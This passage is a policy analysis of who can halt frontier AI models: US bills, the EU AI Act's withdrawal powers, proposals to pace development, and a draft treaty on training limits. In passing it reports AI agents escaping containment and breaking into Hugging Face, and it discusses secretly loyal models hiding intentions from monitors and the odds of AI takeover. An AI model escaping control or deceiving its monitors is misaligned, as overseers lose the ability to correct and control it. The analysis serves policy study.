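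State law is the other point of dispute. In June, Anthropic opposed overriding state laws without a federal law at least as strong as its own framework, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The draft would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The FRONTIER Act would do much the same, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists laws in California, New York and Illinois as its targets. After the backlash, Cimino promised changes clarifying that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's capacity to shut down a model. The power to regulate shutdown capacity would matter most here, because it would give someone outside the federal executive a say over the shutdown mechanism.

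Another critic, Hashim (2026), argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably makes it harder than it is today to keep a dangerous model off the market. He is probably right about the law, since Commerce did not need a judge in June. Whether that is a defect depends on how much one trusts the Commerce Secretary.

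Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, at first called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. He had become more critical by the end of November, when Amodei published more ambitious proposals. Bullock pointed out that the draft was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported and that it attempted none of what Amodei now recommended. Anthropic could respond to this criticism by endorsing a stronger bill.

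### Whether any trigger covers an obedient AI

All of these proposals mainly address weapons, cyberattacks and AI that escapes control. A person who seized power using AI that fully obeyed them might not trigger any of the proposals.

Under the Kill Switch Act, loss of control requires a goal that the developer or operator did not intend, but a system that helps a chief executive seize power is pursuing the goal its developer's leader gave it. A secretly loyal system might still cause a covered incident by hiding its intentions from a monitoring mechanism, because the bill doesn't require that concealment to be unintended. But the concealment has to happen outside structured testing, and auditors would be most likely to discover it during a test. If they found the loyalty that way, they might still need evidence from ordinary use before the Secretary could act.

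The FRONTIER Act would cover some violent plots. It would apply if a plotter used a model to build a cyberweapon that threatened enough damage, even if the model was obeying orders. A secretly loyal system in the armed forces could also qualify by evading the control of its user, the army, if more than 50 people were likely to die or be seriously injured. A bloodless coup would probably fall below the thresholds. Rigging an election or blackmailing legislators probably would too, unless the financial damage was enormous. The bill's reporting rules have a similar gap, since they cover a model that deceives its developer but not one that deceives everyone else on the developer's behalf.

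Anthropic's draft has similar thresholds and a shorter list of causes, so it would cover no more of these cases and possibly fewer.

Only Sanders and Casar address political power directly. Their definition of superintelligence includes systems able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. The definition depends on what a system can do, whether on its own or for a person, so it could apply before any plot began. But it would be hard to administer, because evaluators would have to judge whether a model could overthrow a government and would have no safe way to test this. It also would not cover a less capable model that gave a small group just enough help to take power.

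A narrower addition to the FRONTIER Act would be easier to apply. It could let a judge suspend a model when a licensed assessor found credible evidence of a hidden loyalty, without requiring any deaths or damage. The bill already gives assessors access to a developer's systems, staff and unredacted records, and their work covers internal use.

That would help against a company head but much less against a president, who could demand loyal AI openly. The FRONTIER Act excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. Agencies need some such exclusion for ordinary military and intelligence work. But a president attempting an executive coup would claim that each step was lawful, and the first official to judge that claim would be a Commerce Secretary whom the president had appointed and could dismiss.

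## The European Union's power to take a model off the market

Since 2 August 2026, EU law has allowed the European Commission, the EU's executive body, to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model. The US Congress is still debating who should be able to order a stop.

The EU's power to take a model off the market comes from the AI Act, which it adopted in 2024. The European Commission describes a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The strictest rules cover models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in this group. That threshold is a tenth of the one in the FRONTIER Act. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

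### From a request for documents to a withdrawal

The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules. The main powers are in three articles of the Act, and a full case would go through six steps:

1. **Information request.** Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a developer for documents and other information by a set deadline. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes these requests as legally binding.
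2. **Evaluation.** Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model if the documents don't settle whether the developer is complying, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. A formal alert from the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can prompt an evaluation.
3. **Dialogue and commitments.** Under Article 93, the AI Office may talk to the developer before the Commission requests any measure. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can settle a case without a finding that they broke the rules.
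4. **Measure.** The Commission can request compliance with certain duties, steps to reduce a risk, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model.
5. **Fine.** A developer that refuses a measure risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Lawfare puts 3% at more than €9 billion.
6. **Judicial review.** The developer can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU courts, which can cancel, reduce or even increase a fine. A challenge doesn't suspend a decision unless the court orders it.

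The dialogue is optional and, on a literal reading of Article 93, so is the evaluation before a withdrawal. The Commission can demand steps to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". A restriction, withdrawal or recall is more drastic, but it need only be "necessary and appropriate", which is a vaguer test. EU law requires all such measures to be proportionate, so a court would probably not let the Commission recall a model over missing paperwork. But a developer couldn't tell from Article 93 what would get its model taken off the European market.

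The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems rather than models. Withdrawing a system stops further supply, while recalling it means getting it back from customers or disabling it. If a model runs on its developer's servers, either measure would amount to cutting off European users. Neither would do much to stop people using an open-weight model, because those who had downloaded the weights would still have them.

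Article 93 also sets no time limit on a restriction and no test for lifting one, so a developer would have to satisfy the Commission or win in court to get its model back on the market.

### Urgent measures

The Commission adopted a faster procedure in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, which took effect on 10 August. Before opening formal proceedings, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It must first find that the developer broke the Act, but this finding need only be *prima facie*, or based on how the evidence looks at first sight. A developer that had followed every rule could therefore release a dangerous model without facing this kind of order.

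The regulation doesn't limit how long an interim measure can last. Its legal basis is also open to challenge. It relies on two provisions of the AI Act that let the Commission write detailed rules for evaluations and for proceedings that lead to fines, and neither mentions emergency bans. By contrast, the EU put the Commission's interim powers over online platforms in the Digital Services Act itself. A developer could argue that the Commission has used a procedural regulation to create a power that the EU's legislators never granted. The US Commerce Department's order in June faced a similar objection.

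### What inspectors may see

Forethought wanted auditors who look for secret loyalties to have full access to a model's internals, and the Commission can demand almost that much. Under the implementing regulation, its inspectors may get the source code, the weights, the hosting infrastructure, and every level of access that the developer's own staff have. The Commission can also make the developer turn off any logging that would record what the inspectors do, so a chief executive with something to hide would find it harder to learn which tests they were running.

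An outside expert who can copy a model's weights could leak them or lose them to a hacker, so the regulation requires these experts to follow security protocols. The Commission must also check that they are independent of developers, including by reviewing any contracts with them from at least the previous 12 months.

The Commission may not have enough people to use this access well. Earlier in 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on what developers tell it. For now, it still relies mostly on information from developers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three civil society groups complain that the most demanding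 duties rest on developers' own declarations. The groups want the EU to be able to verify these declarations, including those about how much compute a developer uses.

### Whether concentrated power is a systemic risk

Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* includes the legal definition of systemic risk alongside the article. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which includes products that other companies build on a model.

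A secret loyalty in a model on sale in Europe would fit this definition well. If ministries and their suppliers used the model, the loyalty would spread to everything they built on it and threaten public security. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. It fits less well when a chief executive in California uses an unreleased model to plan a seizure of power, because a model that nobody else uses has no value chain.

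The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which experts drew up for the Commission in 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation could cover a campaign to distort what voters or senior officials believe. An appendix lists concentration of power and risks to democratic processes among examples of other risks for developers to consider.

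This gives the Commission a basis for asking about concentrated power, but it does less to make developers look for that risk. Each developer decides for itself whether a risk outside the four is systemic for its model, so a company's leaders would in effect be judging whether they themselves were a danger.

### Training, testing and internal use

The Commission's power covers a model's supply on the EU market. If an American company trains a model in Texas and never offers it in Europe, the Commission has nothing to withdraw. Frontier capabilities mainly develop outside the EU, as the Council of the EU acknowledges, so the Commission can rarely stop a model's development. Its main leverage is the income that developers earn in Europe.

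The Act mostly doesn't cover internal use, even by a company that sells in Europe. Its preamble excludes models that a company uses only for internal processes, provided those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. An automated research team inside a developer could meet both conditions. The Act also exempts AI systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

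The Commission's power over incidents during pre-release testing is disputed. The Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think this puts the summer's incidents outside the Commission's authority. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules don't apply during tests, but argued that they start to apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face break-in.

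On that reading, the Commission could act only after containment had failed. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, people familiar with the Commission's plans suggested a broader argument, that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act partly supports this argument because it requires developers to reduce systemic risks from a model's development as well as its sale. The Commission's case would be stronger if the model later went on sale in Europe.

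### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission sent its first formal requests in late August. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the Commission had sent safety questions to about 10 companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers. It asked how they secured their models, used outside evaluators and monitored models already on the market. Separate requests covered copyright and training data.

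On 9 October, the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents. The Commission then questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. Bloomberg dates the questioning to October, while Virkkunen said in Lisbon on 9 November that the Commission had sent specific questions the previous Friday. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected Europe and what the companies had changed. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new models are getting harder to monitor.

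Both companies had reported incidents to the Commission and had briefed officials on the first ones before making them public. But Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. The Commission's power depends on developers' reports, so it is weaker if the developers don't know what happened either.

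The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" so far. It had not fined either company or taken any model off the market.

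### Safeguards and speed

Developers have better protection under the AI Act than Anthropic had in June. Before ordering a measure, the Commission must normally state its grounds and give the developer at least 10 working days to respond. The Act borrows this rule from the EU's law on product checks. In an urgent case, the Commission can act first and hear the developer afterwards. Before fining a developer, it must also send its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a written reply and give the developer access to the file.

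The Commission is also badly placed to seize power with AI. It has no army and no frontier model. Its members come from 27 countries and answer to no single head of government, and the European Parliament can vote them out as a group.

A subtler abuse would be to favour European companies. Virkkunen told journalists that the top priority was to speed up the development of European models, so that Europe would not depend on American and Chinese ones. Ordering a foreign model off the market would serve that aim. There is no sign that the Commission has used its powers this way, but Virkkunen both promotes European developers and polices their rivals, which gives those rivals an obvious ground for complaint. Trump already accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

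His hostility could equally make the Commission too timid. Every important step under Articles 92 and 93 is at its discretion. The scientific panel can issue an alert and companies that build on a model can complain, but neither can make the Commission act.

The EU compares worst with the United States on speed. The Commerce Department had two models offline within hours, whereas the Commission was still reading replies more than four months after the Hugging Face break-in. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Commission was investigating past incidents and the developers had already paused some of the work that caused them. The Commission's interim powers might work much faster, but it has not used them yet.

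### The United Kingdom

Britain has no general AI law with a power like Article 93, and its AI Security Institute tests frontier models by agreement with developers. In an emergency that threatened serious damage to human welfare, ministers could make regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 to ban specified activities. These regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, proposed to regulate large data centres and let ministers give regulated operators directions on national security grounds. The government designed the bill to deal with cyberattacks, but a broadly worded direction might also cover the computers that train or run a model.

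## Rules that slow development instead of stopping it

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

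The signatories wanted the option to buy time later but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They included Amodei and four other founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and senior researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter.

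The AI blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, credits this breadth to careful wording, which let people sign without agreeing on how bad the risks were or whether it was time to act. Their comments on the letter's website show how much their views differed. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. The signatories also didn't specify who would control the tools.

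### Four ways to slow down

About a week later, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, published some answers in *How to pace the US frontier*, which sets out four options for domestic rules. The group calls the options tentative and assumes that the federal government would enforce the rules. It is confident that strict pacing should begin by the time companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median estimates for that point range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether strict pacing would already be worthwhile today. They wrote mainly about the risk of losing control of AI, so testing their options against a person who wants power goes beyond what the options were designed for.

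The simplest option is a temporary stop. Each company could use its compute only to run models for outside customers, not for training, experiments or internal use, and would have to leave any spare chips idle. Continued sales would give the company income to meet the minimum payments in its cloud contracts. The group sees this as a stopgap until better rules are ready. It warns that companies might generate training data in advance to use when the stop ended, and that human engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run.

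This rule would be strong against a chief executive plotting to seize power, because it would stop both training and internal use while the public kept its access. But the customers would have to be genuinely independent. A chief executive who secretly controlled one could still use the model through it, and a head of state could become the largest customer.

A milder rule would set minimum shares of compute, such as 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research that the company publishes. The company could use the remaining 5% to make its models more capable. Most research improves both safety and capabilities, and a regulator knows too little about it to separate the two. Requiring publication helps with enforcement because a company that used its safety share to improve its models would bear the whole cost and share the results with every competitor. The AI Futures Project would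 let companies keep some things secret, such as code that reveals a model's design. It would start the safety share at about 5% and raise it once the rule was producing useful safety work without much progress on capabilities.

Auditors with extensive access inside each developer would check how it used its compute. The group would also stop developers from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data, since a developer could otherwise have a customer produce training data with its model and sell it back. Officials would measure the capabilities of all models, including unreleased ones, and adjust the shares if progress was too fast or too slow.

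These shares are far from current practice. Judging by its compute spending, Anthropic devoted about 27% of its compute to paying customers in the first half of 2026. To raise their share of the compute in use to 70% without adding customers, it would have had to leave about 60% of its capacity idle. Yet 5% of a large developer's compute is a lot. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, it would have been about 87,000 H100-equivalents, not much less than the company's entire capacity two years earlier. The allowance would also grow with total capacity, so a company that doubled its capacity could double its research compute.

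Another option would let developers keep training new models but allow only humans and models that had finished training at least nine months earlier to do research. The group recommends choosing between this rule and the minimum shares. In its modelling, the nine-month rule allows faster progress while AI is less capable and slows it more later, when the danger is greater. The rule would also have little effect if AI didn't speed up research much, so sceptics would have less reason to oppose it.

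The nine-month rule would delay a plotter who wanted AI models working as researchers to hide a secret loyalty in the next model. Auditors could use that time to examine those models before they built anything. Auditors would also have to decide which of the models' tasks counted as AI research, which the AI Futures Project thinks is feasible with some practice. Fine-tuning would need its own clear rule, because otherwise a developer could add new abilities to an old model and claim that it still met the age requirement.

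### A monthly cap on risk

For the long run, the group most favours a cap on risk itself. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work would cause a catastrophe over some coming period. Regulators would combine the estimates, giving each assessor the same weight at every company, and no company could exceed the limit. A company could comply by slowing down or by taking precautions that the other rules don't reward, such as choosing a safer but less efficient design, monitoring its models more closely or withdrawing one that misbehaved.

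In an example from the AI Futures Project, getting from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work would take 18 months at full speed. Assessors put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% if nobody slows down, but think a cap could reduce this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, that comes to roughly 1% per company per month.

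Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months. If each company-month carries an independent 1% risk, the chance of getting through all of them is 0.99⁵⁴, or about 58%, so the total risk is about 42%.

Every input here is the authors' illustrative guess, and they say they are highly uncertain about both the speed of progress and the difficulty of making AI safe. They call the resulting limit "enormously high" and compare it with an FAA limit of a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

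The calculation assumes the transition takes 18 months, as it would at full speed, but the cap is meant to slow it down. Better guesses wouldn't fix this problem. If the companies took 30 months and stayed at 1% a month, the total risk would be about 60%. Holding the total to 40% would mean lowering the cap to just under 0.6%. A monthly cap therefore needs to be combined with a limit on total risk.

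The total risk also depends on the number of companies. One company with a 1% monthly risk would have a total risk of only about 17% over 18 months. A regulator who took this arithmetic at face value would have reason to favour a single developer, which would concentrate control of frontier AI even further.

The cap would also miss the risk that someone uses an obedient AI to seize power. Assessors in the example estimate the chance that AI takes power from people, so a model that reliably obeyed its developer's chief executive might score well whatever the executive planned to do with it. The AI Futures Project suggests several thresholds for different levels of harm. A regulator could add one for a seizure of power by humans, but estimating that risk would mean judging the intentions of specific executives and officials.

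### Whether uniform rules are harder to turn on one company

The AI Futures Project concedes that a malicious government could abuse risk assessments more easily than the group's other options. A limit on compute "would apply to all frontier companies equally", and the group claims that a government could not use one against a company it disliked. A company might still bribe officials to overlook a breach, but the group argues that such corruption is easier to catch when the rule is a number, whereas nobody could prove that an assessor's judgement was biased.

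The same percentage can still affect companies very differently. A 70% minimum would barely affect a company that already sold most of its capacity, but it could force a research laboratory with few customers to close. Google and Meta also run AI inside their own products. Someone would have to decide whether people using a search engine or a social network count as outside customers, and that decision could determine whether the two companies had to change anything.

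Officials would also control the timing. If they raised the customer share just before a rival's largest training run, the rule would hurt that rival most even though it applied to everyone. Auditors could let a favoured company keep more of its safety research secret.

Numerical limits restrict a vindictive official more than expert judgements do, but they don't make discrimination impossible. A company accused of giving customers only 60% of its compute could show a court its usage records, whereas one accused of running a 2% risk could only find an expert who disagreed. In June, Commerce relied on an evaluation that it never published, which would have been harder if it had needed to allege a breach of a numerical limit.

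Uniform rules also don't stop a government from acquiring the compute for itself. Unless the law excluded them, sales to ministries and armed forces would count towards the 70%. A president could then buy up the capacity that the rule had taken away from research.

### Would restraint at home let China catch up?

The AI Futures Project estimates that American developers lead China by about four to eight months in raw capabilities. It thinks Chinese developers owe much of their progress to distilling American models and using algorithms discovered in the United States. They would lose part of that help if American progress stopped, so it estimates that China would need about a year to catch up with a United States that had halted completely. If Chinese dominance became imminent before then, the United States could speed up again.

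It also argues that racing may not protect the lead. American companies can't yet keep out hackers who work for a foreign government, so China might steal a superhuman model soon after an American company built it. Slowing down while improving security could leave the United States further ahead when it mattered most.

The one-year figure is a judgement, and a government that relied on it would be taking a large risk. Amodei believes the leading American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If all compute went to customers, existing American models would stay online and Chinese developers could keep distilling them, which would help them reach the frozen frontier but not pass it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi thinks America's lead is larger than Amodei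 suggests, partly because he doubts that China would then push the frontier much further.

The United States could also use up its year of lead before AI became dangerous, leaving it less time later, when a delay might be worth more. The AI Futures Project accepts that this could happen but replies that waiting is also risky, because by the time everyone agreed that companies had automated coding, those companies might have built something more dangerous.

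Neither the US nor the Chinese government has shown much interest in slowing down. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that after Amodei called for pacing in September, Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American hegemony. The two countries have since set up a hotline for AI incidents, but this falls far short of an agreement on pace.

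China's progress would also give officials a convenient reason to lift the limits. A president could cite secret intelligence that China was about to catch up, and the public couldn't check it. A company could use the same excuse about a domestic rival. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes that developers commit to a maximum safe speed, with an exception if they would otherwise fall behind a "demonstrably less cautious competitor". How strict that exception is depends on who judges the evidence, so the judge should not be the person who wants to go faster.

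### Amodei's two essays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei explained why he had come to favor slowing AI development. He wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that current models could teach them a great deal. He believed that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

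Two developments had persuaded Amodei: AI had started to speed up AI research, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within six to 12 months, a similar group of more capable agents could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, as banks sometimes do for their supervisors. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and OpenAI followed. Because laws take time, Amodei also wanted companies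 to start setting voluntary standards in parallel, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

The November essay turned to legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, named five principles for a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describe them in similar terms:

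1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before releasing it.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test models and audit companies. The authorities could block a release, training or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
4. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
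5. The authorities could block the training or deployment of a model that passed a set level of capability without matching improvements in safety.

Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on compute but doesn't say where to set them. Unlike the draft bill Anthropic circulated in October, his plan would let the authorities stop a company's training and internal use of models.

The waiting period limits how often AI can help build a better version of itself. With a 90-day wait, this could happen at most about four times a year, however quickly the research went. A 60-day wait would allow six rounds a year, and the AI Futures Project's nine-month rule would allow little more than one. Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait on itself, which would allow 26. The company may lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

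According to the same report, METR concluded in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, which makes the speed limit look more urgent. The independent measurements available in August had shown no recent acceleration.

A developer might avoid the wait by releasing many small upgrades, none of which counted as much more capable than the last. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Regulators would need to measure the total improvement since the last model that completed its wait.

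The power to extend the wait would be the easiest part to abuse. An agency could keep extending one company's wait while letting its rival's expire. Requiring the agency to publish its reasons for each extension, and to get a judge's approval for a second one, would make that harder without slowing the agency's first response.

Amodei still rejects a full pause. He thinks authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, doesn't want to lose AI's benefits, and believes companies can build it safely. The first reason wouldn't apply if every country took part, so thezvi wants him to say whether he would support such a pause, which would show how much of his opposition depends on China.

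### Too weak, or a grab for power?

Supporters of a ban think Amodei's plan would let companies go too far. On the day Amodei's second essay appeared, Casar wrote that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", Common Dreams reports. Casar's co-sponsor, Sanders, compared the industry to a car heading for a cliff and said the driver should brake instead of just easing off the accelerator.

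Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, called the proposed waiting periods "too fast". He argued that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. His concern has some basis, since a 60-day wait would still allow six rounds of self-improvement in a year, and each could be large. An agency could lengthen the wait, but only if it recognised the danger in time.

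Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, doubted that it would. According to Common Dreams, they argued that nobody knows how to reliably determine a model's future dangers, so approving models case by case could amount to "safety-washing", with companies continuing dangerous work with official approval. Their objection also applies to their own organisation's risk cap, which requires assessors to quantify those dangers. It applies less to the minimum shares and the nine-month rule, which work even if nobody can predict a model's behaviour.

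Other critics suspect Amodei of seeking control of the industry. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an article on a conservative website, claims that the regulations he proposes would depend on organisations tied to Anthropic through money, personal relationships and the effective altruism movement. It concludes that he wants his associates to oversee all American AI development. That overstates the plan, which gives testing to government agencies or to organisations the government licenses. But few groups have the skills to evaluate a frontier model, and many of their staff know people at the AI companies. A law could require evaluators to disclose their funding and let the government assign them, so that companies couldn't choose their own.

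Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a simpler objection. He accepts that the race between companies is dangerous and that regulation could change its direction. But he sees Anthropic as winning that race, and he doesn't think its chief executive should have so much influence over the pace.

According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complains that Amodei writes at length about making AI behave as intended but never asks how to make the officials who could shut it down do the same. He also expects rules for companies with large legal teams to keep newcomers out.

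His point about officials is the strongest of these criticisms. Amodei proposes a defined administrative process for blocking a model, but that alone wouldn't protect a company from an agency head who had already decided the outcome. The point about newcomers is less convincing. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, and a waiting period that applied only to big advances would slow the leader more than its followers. A new company would pay the full cost of audits and evaluators only when it reached the frontier, although that is also when it would begin to threaten the incumbents.

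Embedded evaluators would help only if companies let them see enough. thezvi writes that the companies have made progress but haven't delivered the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. An executive with a secret project would give the same reason for keeping evaluators away from it.

### The gap between what insiders and the public can use

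Elon Musk, who endorsed Amodei's call in September, said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If pacing worked that way, insiders would keep advancing while everyone else waited, which should worry anyone who fears concentrated power.

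The rules differ a great deal in how they would affect this gap:

| Rule | What insiders could do with an unreleased model | Likely effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| All compute to outside customers | Nothing, unless they posed as customers | Closes it |
| Minimum shares | Use it within the research allowance | Slows its growth, but a small group could still use the model |
| Nine-month rule | Anything except AI research | Could reverse it for research only |
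| Cap on assessed risk | Whatever assessors judged safe | Depends on the assessors |
| Amodei's waiting period | Anything except improving the next models, until the wait ends | Narrows it only if release comes first |

The AI Futures Project expects its nine-month rule to produce a "negative internal-public gap", in which the public gets a model before its developer can use it for AI research. A company that couldn't use a model to build the next one would have more reason to sell it. However, the rule wouldn't require a release, and it wouldn't stop insiders from using the model to plan a political campaign or break into a military network.

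Slower progress would also narrow the gap. A rule that kept research at its old speed would prevent a four-month delay before release from amounting to 20 months of progress at that speed, as long as companies didn't respond by delaying their releases longer.

Anthropic's recent conduct suggests that rules that slow development might give a company's staff access to new models before the public. According to The Straits Times, the company has paused general releases of new frontier models and delayed the full internal deployment of one of them. The internal delay lasts 14 days, but the pause on releases has no end date. Under these rules, Anthropic's staff could start using a new model to develop the next one after two weeks, while the public was still waiting for it.

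Lawmakers could prevent this by starting the waiting period when independent evaluators receive full access to the model, including any version without the public safeguards. Under Amodei's plan, a company could let most of the 60 to 90 days pass before any outsider had examined the model. With this change, a company that delayed the evaluators' access would also delay its own research, and it wouldn't have to release a dangerous model to the public to start the waiting period.

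## A draft international agreement to halt large training runs

A domestic limit binds only developers within one government's reach. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, developers in a third country would probably reach the frontier in a couple of years. They therefore propose a global treaty led by the United States and China. It would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades.

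The draft comes from MIRI, the nonprofit that proposed the "Off Switch". In the report that introduced that idea, Barnett and Scher listed about 400 open research questions, including which computers governments would have to monitor during a halt. The draft agreement followed six months later, and its fifteen articles answer many of those questions. It aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the text as one example of such an agreement, and Scher and colleagues call its numbers best guesses.

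### The limits on training

Article IV sets limits by the number of operations a training run uses.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No report or approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| New model, over 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, over 10²³ | Prohibited |

The draft's upper limit on training compute is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and a hundredth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, used about three times as much compute as the draft would allow, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They set the limit low to leave a margin for better training methods.

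For a run in the middle band, the government concerned would report to a new international agency, the Coalition Technical Body. The report would include all the training code, and the agency's staff would get supervised access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing, after checking that it used only techniques on an approved list. If monitoring revealed worrying abilities or behaviour, the agency could pause the run until it judged it safe to continue. It could also grant exceptions, even above the upper limit, for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

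Runs in the lowest band would have no oversight. That spares hobbyists, but it would also let a chief executive fine-tune an existing model in private. It is unclear whether 10²² operations would be enough to give a frontier model a secret loyalty. Articles II and IV also don't specify whether several small runs on the same model count as one, so negotiators would need to add a rule.

### Finding and tracking the chips

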